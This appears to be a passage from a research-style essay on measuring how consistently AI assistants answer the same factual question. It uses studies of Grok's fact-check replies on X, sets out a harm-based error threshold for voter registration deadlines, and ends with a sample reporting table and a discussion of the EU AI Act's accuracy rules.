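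Grok therefore matched the professionals almost as often as they matched each other. This is only limited reassurance, because experts share no verdict on many of these posts, and a tester would struggle to write an answer key for them. The match rate also doesn't measure stability, since it compares different judges rather than repeated answers from one. The February version of the study has the same limitation where it compares Grok with Perplexity. The two agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other called it false.

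For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) randomly sampled Grok's replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025, by searching X minute by minute. They matched 169,137 replies with the questions that prompted them, which concerned 69,157 different posts. About 18% of the questions asked Grok to verify something, and 37% asked for other information. The study did not assess whether the answers were right. About 77% of the users asked Grok only once, and the median reply had 44 views, so a person who got a wrong answer would seldom have seen a different answer that Grok gave someone else.

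Wack and Warren's collection, the most recent of the three, is a 10% random sample of the questions to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample had 47,899 questions. After removing deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 23,572 clear verdicts of true or false, on 19,042 posts. Grok's first clear verdict was "true" for 51.4% of these posts. They also had a Perplexity model assess 600 cases independently. Where it could reach a judgement, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones.

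Nobody designed these collections to measure answer stability, and random sampling makes them less suitable for it. A 10% sample of replies keeps only about one pair in a hundred, because both replies have to be drawn. A researcher who wants to know whether replies agree should instead sample posts and collect every reply under each one.

### Why a steady total says little about single posts

Wack and Warren tried different ways of assigning a single verdict to each post, and the share of posts that Grok judged true stayed within a percentage point of 51.4% under all of them. The share was between 49% and 58% for each of their ten named topics. These steady shares do not establish that Grok's verdicts were stable.

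But an overall share of "true" replies is compatible with almost any degree of stability. If Grok always said "true" under half of the posts and always said "false" under the rest, the share would be 50%, and users asking about the same post would always get the same answer. If it instead picked "true" or "false" at random for each reply, with equal odds, the share would also be about 50%, but two users asking about the same post would get different answers half the time.

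When Wack and Warren left out posts with conflicting verdicts, the number of posts fell from 19,042 to 18,809, so 233 posts had received both a "true" and a "false". That is 1.2% of the posts, but most posts had just one verdict in the sample and could not have shown a conflict. There were 4,530 more verdicts than posts, so at most 4,530 posts had two or more. Conflicts therefore affected at least 5% of the posts that could have shown one.

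The conflicts also largely cancelled out in the total. Counting a post as true if it ever received a "true" raises the share from 51.4% to 52.1%, so about 135 posts got a "false" first and a "true" later. The other 100 or so went from "true" to "false". Another 338 posts first got a mixed reply or a refusal and later a clear verdict.

None of this directly measures answer stability. The replies under one post may be hours or days apart, so some reversals were probably updates. Coding errors could also create apparent reversals, even though two coders who both saw a clear verdict in a reply nearly always agreed on whether it was "true" or "false". Misreading 2% of the verdicts would create false conflicts in about 4% of pairs, close to the 5% minimum. Wack and Warren have published the identifiers and coded verdicts for every question, so it should be possible to get a better estimate by pairing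 the verdicts by post and time.

### Estimating stability from a log

A log can yield a reasonable estimate in six steps:

1. Draw a sample of posts, and collect every question to Grok under them with its reply and the time of each.
2. Keep questions that ask the same thing in the same language. "Is this true?" and "Is this correct?" can go together, but "Where is this?" is a different question.
3. Pair replies to equivalent questions that Grok posted close together, for example within ten minutes.
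4. Exclude every pair with a known change between its two replies, such as a new community note, a published fact check or an announced model update.
5. Sort the replies into answer groups, without looking at the times.
6. For each question, divide the number of matching pairs by the number of eligible pairs, and then average the results over the questions.

The fourth step needs a margin of time because X does not record the exact minute a note appears under a post. Notes usually appear late enough to leave a usable period beforehand. Among the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that eventually displayed a note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 5.7% of these posts displayed a note before that question.

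Averaging over questions prevents one viral post from deciding the result. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of replies, so a hypothetical post with 300 replies close together would produce 44,850 pairs, while one with three replies would produce three.

| Question | Eligible pairs | Matching pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this war video real? | 1,000 | 570 | 57% |
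| Is this claim about a new tax true? | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Is this transfer rumour true? | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Pooling all the pairs gives 58% agreement, close to the result for the war video alone. Averaging over the three questions gives 82%. To describe a typical user's experience instead of a typical question, a researcher could weight each question by the number of people who asked it, but not by the number of pairs.

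The researcher can also check, as Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did, whether disagreement rises with the time between two replies. If it does, the fourth step probably missed something that was changing, and the researcher should rely on the pairs of replies closest in time.

Researchers could try this procedure on *@grokSet* (2026), a collection of more than a million posts from about 180,000 conversations involving Grok. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests for fact checks, which could help researchers find posts with many near-identical questions. The tracker shows only one "median" reply for each post, so researchers can't use it to measure how much the replies differed.

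### What can distort the estimate

The effect of a question's wording is easy to underestimate. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. Grok replied to a question in English that the video was real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but replied to a question in Arabic that it had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, but they may differ because of the language rather than chance. Leading questions such as "this is fake, right?" could have a similar effect. The safest estimate of stability compares only answers to identically worded questions, and a second estimate that includes similar questions can show how much the result depends on that restriction.

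The thread around a question can also influence the reply. Willison (2025) quotes a July 2025 explanation from Grok's account that an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of a user had made replies stick too closely to earlier posts in the thread. Two people who ask about the same video in different branches of a discussion may therefore give Grok different inputs. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues studied 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025 and found that half of the calls to Grok came deep in a thread. About 37% were direct replies to the opening post, and these are the best to compare. Even in these cases, Grok's answers may not be independent, since it also searches X, where it could find rumours or its own earlier answers.

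Many replies are missing from any log. Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that mentioned it during Mei and colleagues' study, and 15% of the collected replies were no longer retrievable 48 hours later. Wack and Warren recovered replies to 75% of their questions and warn that a missing reply does not prove that Grok never answered. Most of the deleted replies that Mei and colleagues checked had disappeared because the user deleted the question, which may be harmless. But RTÉ describes a reply, since deleted, that placed a fire at Glasgow's Central Station in Tel Aviv. If wrong replies disappear more often than right ones, the remaining replies will make Grok's answers look more stable than they were. Suppose Grok answers "false" 72 times and "true" 28 times, and 20 of the "true" replies disappear. Two randomly chosen replies would disagree about 40% of the time in the full set, but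 only about 18% of the time among the surviving replies. Collecting replies soon after Grok posts them, as Mei and colleagues did every hour, reduces this problem.

Some people who ask "is this true?" aren't looking for an answer. Wack and Warren's software classified 24% of the questions as rhetorical or not really questions, and Bobek and colleagues classified 10% of all prompts as humour. Grok may answer a joke with a joke, which would look like instability when compared with a serious reply. Leaving out insincere questions raised Wack and Warren's share of "true" verdicts only from 51.4% to 53.2%, but the effect on agreement between replies could be larger. Whoever sorts the questions should do so without seeing the replies, as in Wack and Warren's study, because an odd reply could tempt them to dismiss the question as a joke.

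Viral posts are over-represented however the researcher weights the questions, because answers can be compared only when at least two people ask about the same post. In Mei and colleagues' data, the posts that opened conversations had a median of 39,304 views. Popular posts may be harder to judge because people argue about them, or easier because journalists have written about them, so the direction of the bias is unclear. An estimate from logs applies only to posts that several people asked about at nearly the same time. Comparing moderately popular posts with very popular ones would at least show whether agreement depends on popularity.

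The people in these logs did not agree to take part in a study, and some later delete what they wrote. Mei and colleagues summarised users' posts instead of quoting them. Wack and Warren released post identifiers and codes but no text, usernames or user identifiers, so anyone repeating the analysis has to fetch the posts from X again. This respects deletions but makes the study harder to repeat exactly over time. Researchers need only the time and answer group of each reply to estimate stability, so they can publish those without saying who asked.

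### What only private logs could show

Public replies on X come from one assistant and mostly concern disputed posts, so they are weak evidence of what happens when thousands of people privately ask ChatGPT or Gemini for the same registration deadline. Only the companies have those conversations and the exact input behind each answer, including the system prompt, model version, retrieved pages and any saved details about the user. With these records, a company could find pairs of people who asked the same thing within minutes, count how often the answers matched, and trace each mismatch to its source. It could also measure how much stability differs between people with and without personal settings.

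Mei and colleagues mention that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have studied anonymous chat logs, and the findings they describe are about what people use assistants for, such as work, advice and personal tasks. Counting how often answers match would require much the same access, as well as a record of when each fact changed, which the logs do not contain.

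## How much stability high-stakes use requires, and how to report it

How stable an assistant's answers need to be depends on how much a wrong answer could harm the person who gets it. An assistant does little harm if it changes which robot vacuum cleaner it lists first. But if 100,000 people ask when voter registration closes and 1% get a date that is too late, some of those 1,000 people will lose their chance to vote. No general cut-off for stability suits both cases, although psychology seems to offer one.

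### Where 0.70 and 0.90 come from

Researchers often call a reliability coefficient of 0.70 acceptable and ask for 0.90 for tests used to make decisions about individuals. They usually cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally for these numbers. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, checked the passage and found that Nunnally's advice depended on the purpose of the test.

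| Purpose | Reliability that Nunnally recommended |
|---|---|
| Early research, where a rough measure saves time | 0.70 or higher |
| Basic research on correlations and group averages | 0.80 |
| Important decisions that depend on one person's score | At least 0.90, preferably 0.95 |

Lance and colleagues also checked how articles in 11 journals used Nunnally's book between 2000 and 2004. Of the 40 articles that cited it for the 0.70 cut-off, 26 reported basic or applied research, for which Nunnally had recommended a higher cut-off.

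The higher levels were meant for decisions such as college admission and professional licensing. Nunnally found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted" in such cases. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 4.7 points at a reliability of 0.90 and 3.4 points at 0.95. Psychologists still use these levels. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)*, a recent critique of a widely used questionnaire, applies them to decisions about insurance benefits and child custody.

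Other specialists reject the cut-offs even for tests of people. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls the advice misguided, because anyone who wants to measure an individual precisely should look at the standard error itself. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that the cost of improving a test varies between fields, so a general standard may be impossible.

The cut-offs fit factual answers even less well. As shown earlier, a system that is right 99% of the time on every question still has a reliability of 0. An intelligence score that is off by 4.7 points is still roughly right, but a registration deadline that is one day late is wrong. A reliability of 0.90 also doesn't mean that 90% of answers match, and even 90% agreement would be far too low for a deadline, because one person in ten would get a different answer.

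### A threshold based on consequences

A better threshold starts from the harm that wrong answers cause. Let N be the number of people who ask, q the chance that an answer is materially wrong (wrong in a way that could change what someone does), c the chance that a person discovers the error in time, and h the average harm to a person who does not. The expected harm is

N × q × (1 − c) × h.

If T is the most harm that society is willing to accept, the highest acceptable error rate is

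q = T / (N(1 − c)h).

Take an assistant that gives some people a registration deadline that is too late, and assume the following:

- 100,000 people in one state ask it for the deadline.
- Half of those who get a wrong date learn the right one in time.
- One in five of the others is still unregistered when the real deadline passes, and so cannot vote.
- The state is willing to accept ten lost votes from this cause.

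If 2% of answers are wrong, 200 people lose their vote (100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2). To keep the number down to ten, the error rate must not exceed 0.1%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| A million people ask | 0.01% |
| 90% of those misled learn the right date in time | 0.5% |
| People can also register at the polls, so only 1 in 100 of the uncorrected lose their vote | 2% |

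The number of people asking can easily be this large. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The chance of correction is harder to estimate. In September 2025, 47% of British adults who search the web with AI told the consumer group Which? that they trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, and people who trust an answer have less reason to check it.

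Current assistants are probably well above 0.1%. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products, which it commissioned before the 2026 midterm elections. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises NPR's report on the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

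q should be the smaller figure, 5.9%, because more than half of the faulty answers would probably not have changed what a voter did. At that rate, 590 people in the example would lose their vote. But 5.9% is an average over many questions and seven products, and the products differed greatly. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, and ChatGPT on one in ten.

A fixed limit on total harm requires a lower error rate from more popular products. A company might object to this because each voter's risk is the same however many others ask, but a popular product can also spread the cost of preventing errors over more users. A fairer objection is that people would otherwise ask a neighbour or read an old web page, which can also be wrong, so an assistant with an error rate of 1% might reduce the number of lost votes overall. T should therefore reflect what a provider could reasonably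 prevent, and not just what would happen without the product.

The formula gives the same total number of wrong answers whether errors are stable or unstable, but the errors are distributed differently. If 100,000 people ask in each of 50 states and every state's answer is wrong in 2% of runs, 2,000 people in each state get a wrong date. If one state's answer is always wrong and the others are always right, all 100,000 wrong answers go to people in that state. The concentrated error is more likely to change the result of an election. It is also much easier to find, because a tester would see it in a single run. A tester who asks only once has a 98% chance of missing an error that appears in 2% of runs.

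### What 300 matching answers establish

With a leading-answer share of 95%, there is only a 60% chance that ten people will all get the leading answer. In larger groups, even much higher shares leave somebody with a different answer:

| Leading-answer share | All of 10 people get it | All of 100 people | All of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Nearly 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Nearly 0% |
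| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

No number of runs can prove that a system never deviates, but a long series without a deviation puts a limit on how often it does. If the true rate of deviations is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 300 runs, it is 0.99%. A tester who sees no deviation in 300 independent runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A single deviation in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

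Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, as the voting example requires, takes about 3,000 runs without a deviation, more than the 2,400 responses de la Fuente and colleagues collected in total across six models, ten states and two languages. At the speed at which Busch-Geertsema and colleagues queried ChatGPT, 300 runs would take about 40 minutes and 3,000 would take nearly seven hours. A registration deadline seldom changes within seven hours, so 3,000 runs are possible for that question, but a death toll would probably change several times during the test.

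Correct runs are weaker evidence of stability when they aren't independent. Suppose a tester makes 30 runs on each of ten days and all 300 are correct. If errors come from outdated pages that dominate the search results for a whole day, the runs from one day succeed or fail together. The tester then has ten independent observations, not 300, and can conclude with 95% confidence only that bad days make up less than 26% of all days (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

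To set a limit on wrong answers, the tester has to check every run against the official date, because a limit on deviations from the usual answer doesn't cover cases where the usual answer is wrong.

### Averages that hide a dangerous question

Suppose a test covers 100 questions about voting. The assistant always answers 99 of them correctly but gives a wrong registration deadline in half its runs. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, and its average pairwise agreement is also about 99.5%. If 100,000 people ask for the deadline, 50,000 get the wrong date and, under the assumptions above, 5,000 of them lose their vote.

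Weighting each question by the number of people who ask it would help, but it could hide poor results on rare questions whose answers some people depend on heavily, such as how to vote from a hospital. Testers should report the weighted average and the questions with the worst results separately.

Testers can't reliably predict which questions will get the least stable answers, so they have to measure each important question individually. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recorded each question's topic, language, source, length and several other features, which together explained only about a fifth of the differences in stability between questions.

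Location can have a similar effect. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a US Senate race that was not taking place. An error like this would barely change a national average, but it could confuse anyone in Missouri who got the same answer.

Picking out the worst questions introduces bias. Suppose the true leading-answer share is 95% for all 100 questions and the tester runs each one ten times. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one question will give the leading answer in seven runs or fewer, making it look much less stable than the rest purely by chance. The tester should rerun the apparent worst questions and report only the new results.

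### Three policies for critical facts

There are three main views about what an assistant should do when someone asks for a critical fact.

High-stakes use requires answers that are nearly identical in substance, though their wording can vary. A voter registration deadline has one official date, so giving different dates has no benefit. Voters would be shocked if an election office gave different dates to different callers, and an assistant that millions of people consult has a similar responsibility to be consistent.

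Critics reply that such a rule is hard to meet and could entrench a wrong answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted partnerships that supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but Schaul and Duncan still found significant errors. These errors show that access to good data is not enough, but they don't prove the rule impossible to meet, because a product can have access to a reliable source without consulting it every time. Requiring answers to match a dated official value, not just each other, would deal with the risk of entrenching an error.

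**Variation is acceptable if the answer shows its uncertainty.** When a fact is unsettled, giving everyone the same confident answer would mislead them. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, calls for assistants to convey how certain a statement is and lists an over-confident tone as a failure. The case for accepting variation is strong for early death tolls and partial vote counts.

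This argument is weak for deadlines, because the date itself is not in doubt. The uncertainty comes from the assistant, and a person who sees a hedged wrong date still doesn't know the right one. Warnings are only useful if they appear mainly on the answers that need them. Google told Which? that Gemini reminds users to double-check information. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 1,000 carry a reminder, users learn only that there is some risk. If the system instead marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 16 of the wrong ones, then 16% of the marked answers are wrong but only 0.4% of the others. A tester can check whether an assistant's warnings are concentrated on its wrong answers in this way.

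**Assistants should refer people to an official source or abstain.** The election office is responsible for the date and can correct it in one place for everyone. States United's research supports this approach, since the answers it tested in early 2026 were often incomplete. Its press release says the assistants connected voters with authoritative election information less than half of the time.

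Abstaining also has drawbacks. The BBC and EBU toolkit counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure, and some people who receive only a link will never open it. In the voting example, 10% of the people who get a wrong date lose their vote. If 0.5% of the people who get only a link lose theirs, abstaining is better only when more than 5% of the dates would be wrong. At an error rate of 2%, 500 out of 100,000 people would lose their vote if the assistant abstained, compared with 200 if it answered.

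The right policy depends on the type of fact. For a deadline, the assistant should give the date from the official page and link to the page so that users can check it. If it cannot reach the page, it should say so and give only the link. For a death toll, it should give the latest official figure with its time and source, and say that the figure may rise. Assistants would then need to give near-identical answers for facts with one official value, but their figures for a developing event could differ as long as each was accurate for the time stated.

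### Whether a stability target rewards bad answers

A company could meet a stability target by storing answers, ignoring new information or refusing to answer. Suppose at 9 a.m. a court extends a registration deadline from October 19 to October 26, and at noon a tester asks each of four hypothetical systems for the deadline 100 times.

| System | New date | Old date | No date | Pairwise agreement |
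|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses yesterday's answer | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always tells people to ask someone else | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Searches the web each time | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Checks the official page each time | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

Pairwise agreement ranks the two least helpful systems first, so the objection is correct about any target that uses stability alone.

Testers can address this by judging stability together with accuracy, freshness and abstention. The first three columns of numbers contain most of the information needed. Reusing an old answer improves agreement but scores poorly on accuracy and freshness, and refusing to answer counts as abstention. Freshness needs a separate measure because a system that is right on most days may still take too long to reflect a change. A tester can report how many hours pass before 99% of runs give the new date.

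In a single combined score, a good result on one measure can make up for a bad one on another. For example, Which? combined ratings for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility into a score out of 100. That is convenient for comparing products, but a reader can't tell from a score of 70 how often the answers were wrong. For critical facts, it is safer to set a separate limit on each measure, such as at most 0.1% wrong answers and at most 2% abstentions.

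Companies could still prepare specifically for the questions in a public test. Auditors can limit this by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often. For official deadlines, though, such preparation may help the public. If a company keeps a table of every state's deadlines and updates it promptly, voters benefit even if its goal was to pass a test.

### What the law and official guidance require

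The European Union's AI Act contains the most relevant legal requirement. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and must "perform consistently" in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the product's instructions.

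Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not set a number for accuracy or consistency. It also uses "consistently" to mean something other than answer stability. A system whose accuracy stays at 90% all year would seem to perform consistently, even if two people who asked it the same question often got different answers.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late, set these dates:

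| High-risk systems | Date on which Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

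A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it important questions. Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but an assistant that tells people when voter registration closes would not normally have that purpose. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification in July. These may make the boundary clearer.

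The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. For the most powerful of these, Article 55 requires evaluation, risk management and cybersecurity, but it sets no minimum for how often two users must get the same answer. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles.

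The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework can apply to chatbots and lists reliability as one feature of trustworthy AI. But it is voluntary and lets organisations decide how much risk is acceptable, so it doesn't set a minimum level of answer stability.

### A reporting standard

Published results on election answers are hard to compare. States United found no factual errors in January and February 2026. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of answers incomplete or outdated. The October figure for outdated or inaccurate answers was 13.9%. Assistants may have changed between these tests, but the tests also covered different products and counted different things as faults. A standard report would let readers see such differences.

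The table below is a completed example. The assistant, the state of Jefferson and all the results are invented. The last column shows who needs each item: the assistant's provider (P), an outside auditor (A) or a member of the public (M).

| Item | Completed example | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Assistant X, free version, labelled "X-4" | P, A, M |
| Access route | Public website, not logged in, new session for each run, default search settings | P, A |
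| Location and language | Internet address in Jefferson's capital, English | P, A |
| Exact question | "What is the last day to register to vote online in Jefferson for the November 3 election?" | P, A, M |
| Times | October 6, 2026: 100 runs each from 9:00, 14:00 and 20:00, each set within 15 minutes | P, A; M needs the date |
| Dated correct answer | October 19, according to the state election office's page at 8:50 and 20:30 | P, A, M |
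| Runs | 300 | P, A |
| Equivalence rule | Answers match if they give the same date for online registration; two people sorted them | P, A |
| Distribution of answers | October 19: 279. October 20: 12. October 26, the deadline under an old law: 3. No date: 6 | P, A |
| Agreement | Leading-answer share 93.0% (95% interval 89.5% to 95.4%); pairwise agreement 0.87 | P, A |
| Materially wrong | 15 answers, or 5.0% (3.1% to 8.1%), all too late | P, A, M |
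| Abstentions | 6, or 2.0% (0.9% to 4.3%), all with a link to the official page | P, A, M |
| Failed requests | 6 of 306: four timeouts and two login pages, all excluded | P, A |
| Worst questions | Out of 40 questions, the three worst in repeat tests of 300 runs: registering at a college address (34 wrong), requesting a mail ballot (21) and this one (15) | P, A, M |

The intervals treat the runs as independent. Four of the wrong answers came in the morning, five in the afternoon and six in the evening, so there is no sign that they clustered at particular times. The results still describe only one day, one location and one wording.

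With the earlier assumptions, 500 people would lose their vote at an error rate of 5%, which is 50 times the limit of ten. Even the lower end of the interval gives about 30 times the limit, so the tester can conclude that the assistant fails without more runs. In the first round of this invented test, with 30 runs of each of the 40 questions, 0.8% of all answers were wrong, and a report that gave only this average would have hidden the problem.

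Abstentions and failed requests need separate entries because they mean different things to users. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, for example, list 592 requests for clarification, 168 refusals and 653 failures separately. The consumer group Which? handled missing answers less transparently. Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, and Which? adjusted the product's score in proportion, which assumes that the 12 missing answers would have been as good as the others. Its description of the test conditions is otherwise a good model. Which? used a British internet address and a clean browser, and reset the computer to the same state between runs.

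A provider has to fix the errors, so it needs more than the table contains. For each of the 15 wrong answers, it should save the full input, the retrieved pages and the exact model version, to find out whether the error came from an old page, a particular server or chance. It should also repeat the test after every update to the product and whenever an official date changes.

An outside auditor needs enough detail to repeat the test, and the full text of every answer to check how the tester grouped the answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues published their questions, responses and code for this purpose. Auditors also need some access to the company's records, since a public website doesn't show every change to a system. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there is now broad agreement on independent auditing with access to companies' systems.

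The public mostly needs to know how often the answer was wrong, in which direction, and where to find the right one. In this example, a short notice would be enough: "On October 6, about 5 in 100 answers from Assistant X gave a deadline for online registration that was too late. The deadline is October 19. Please confirm it on the state election office's website." Agreement figures would be less useful to a voter because they don't show which date is correct.
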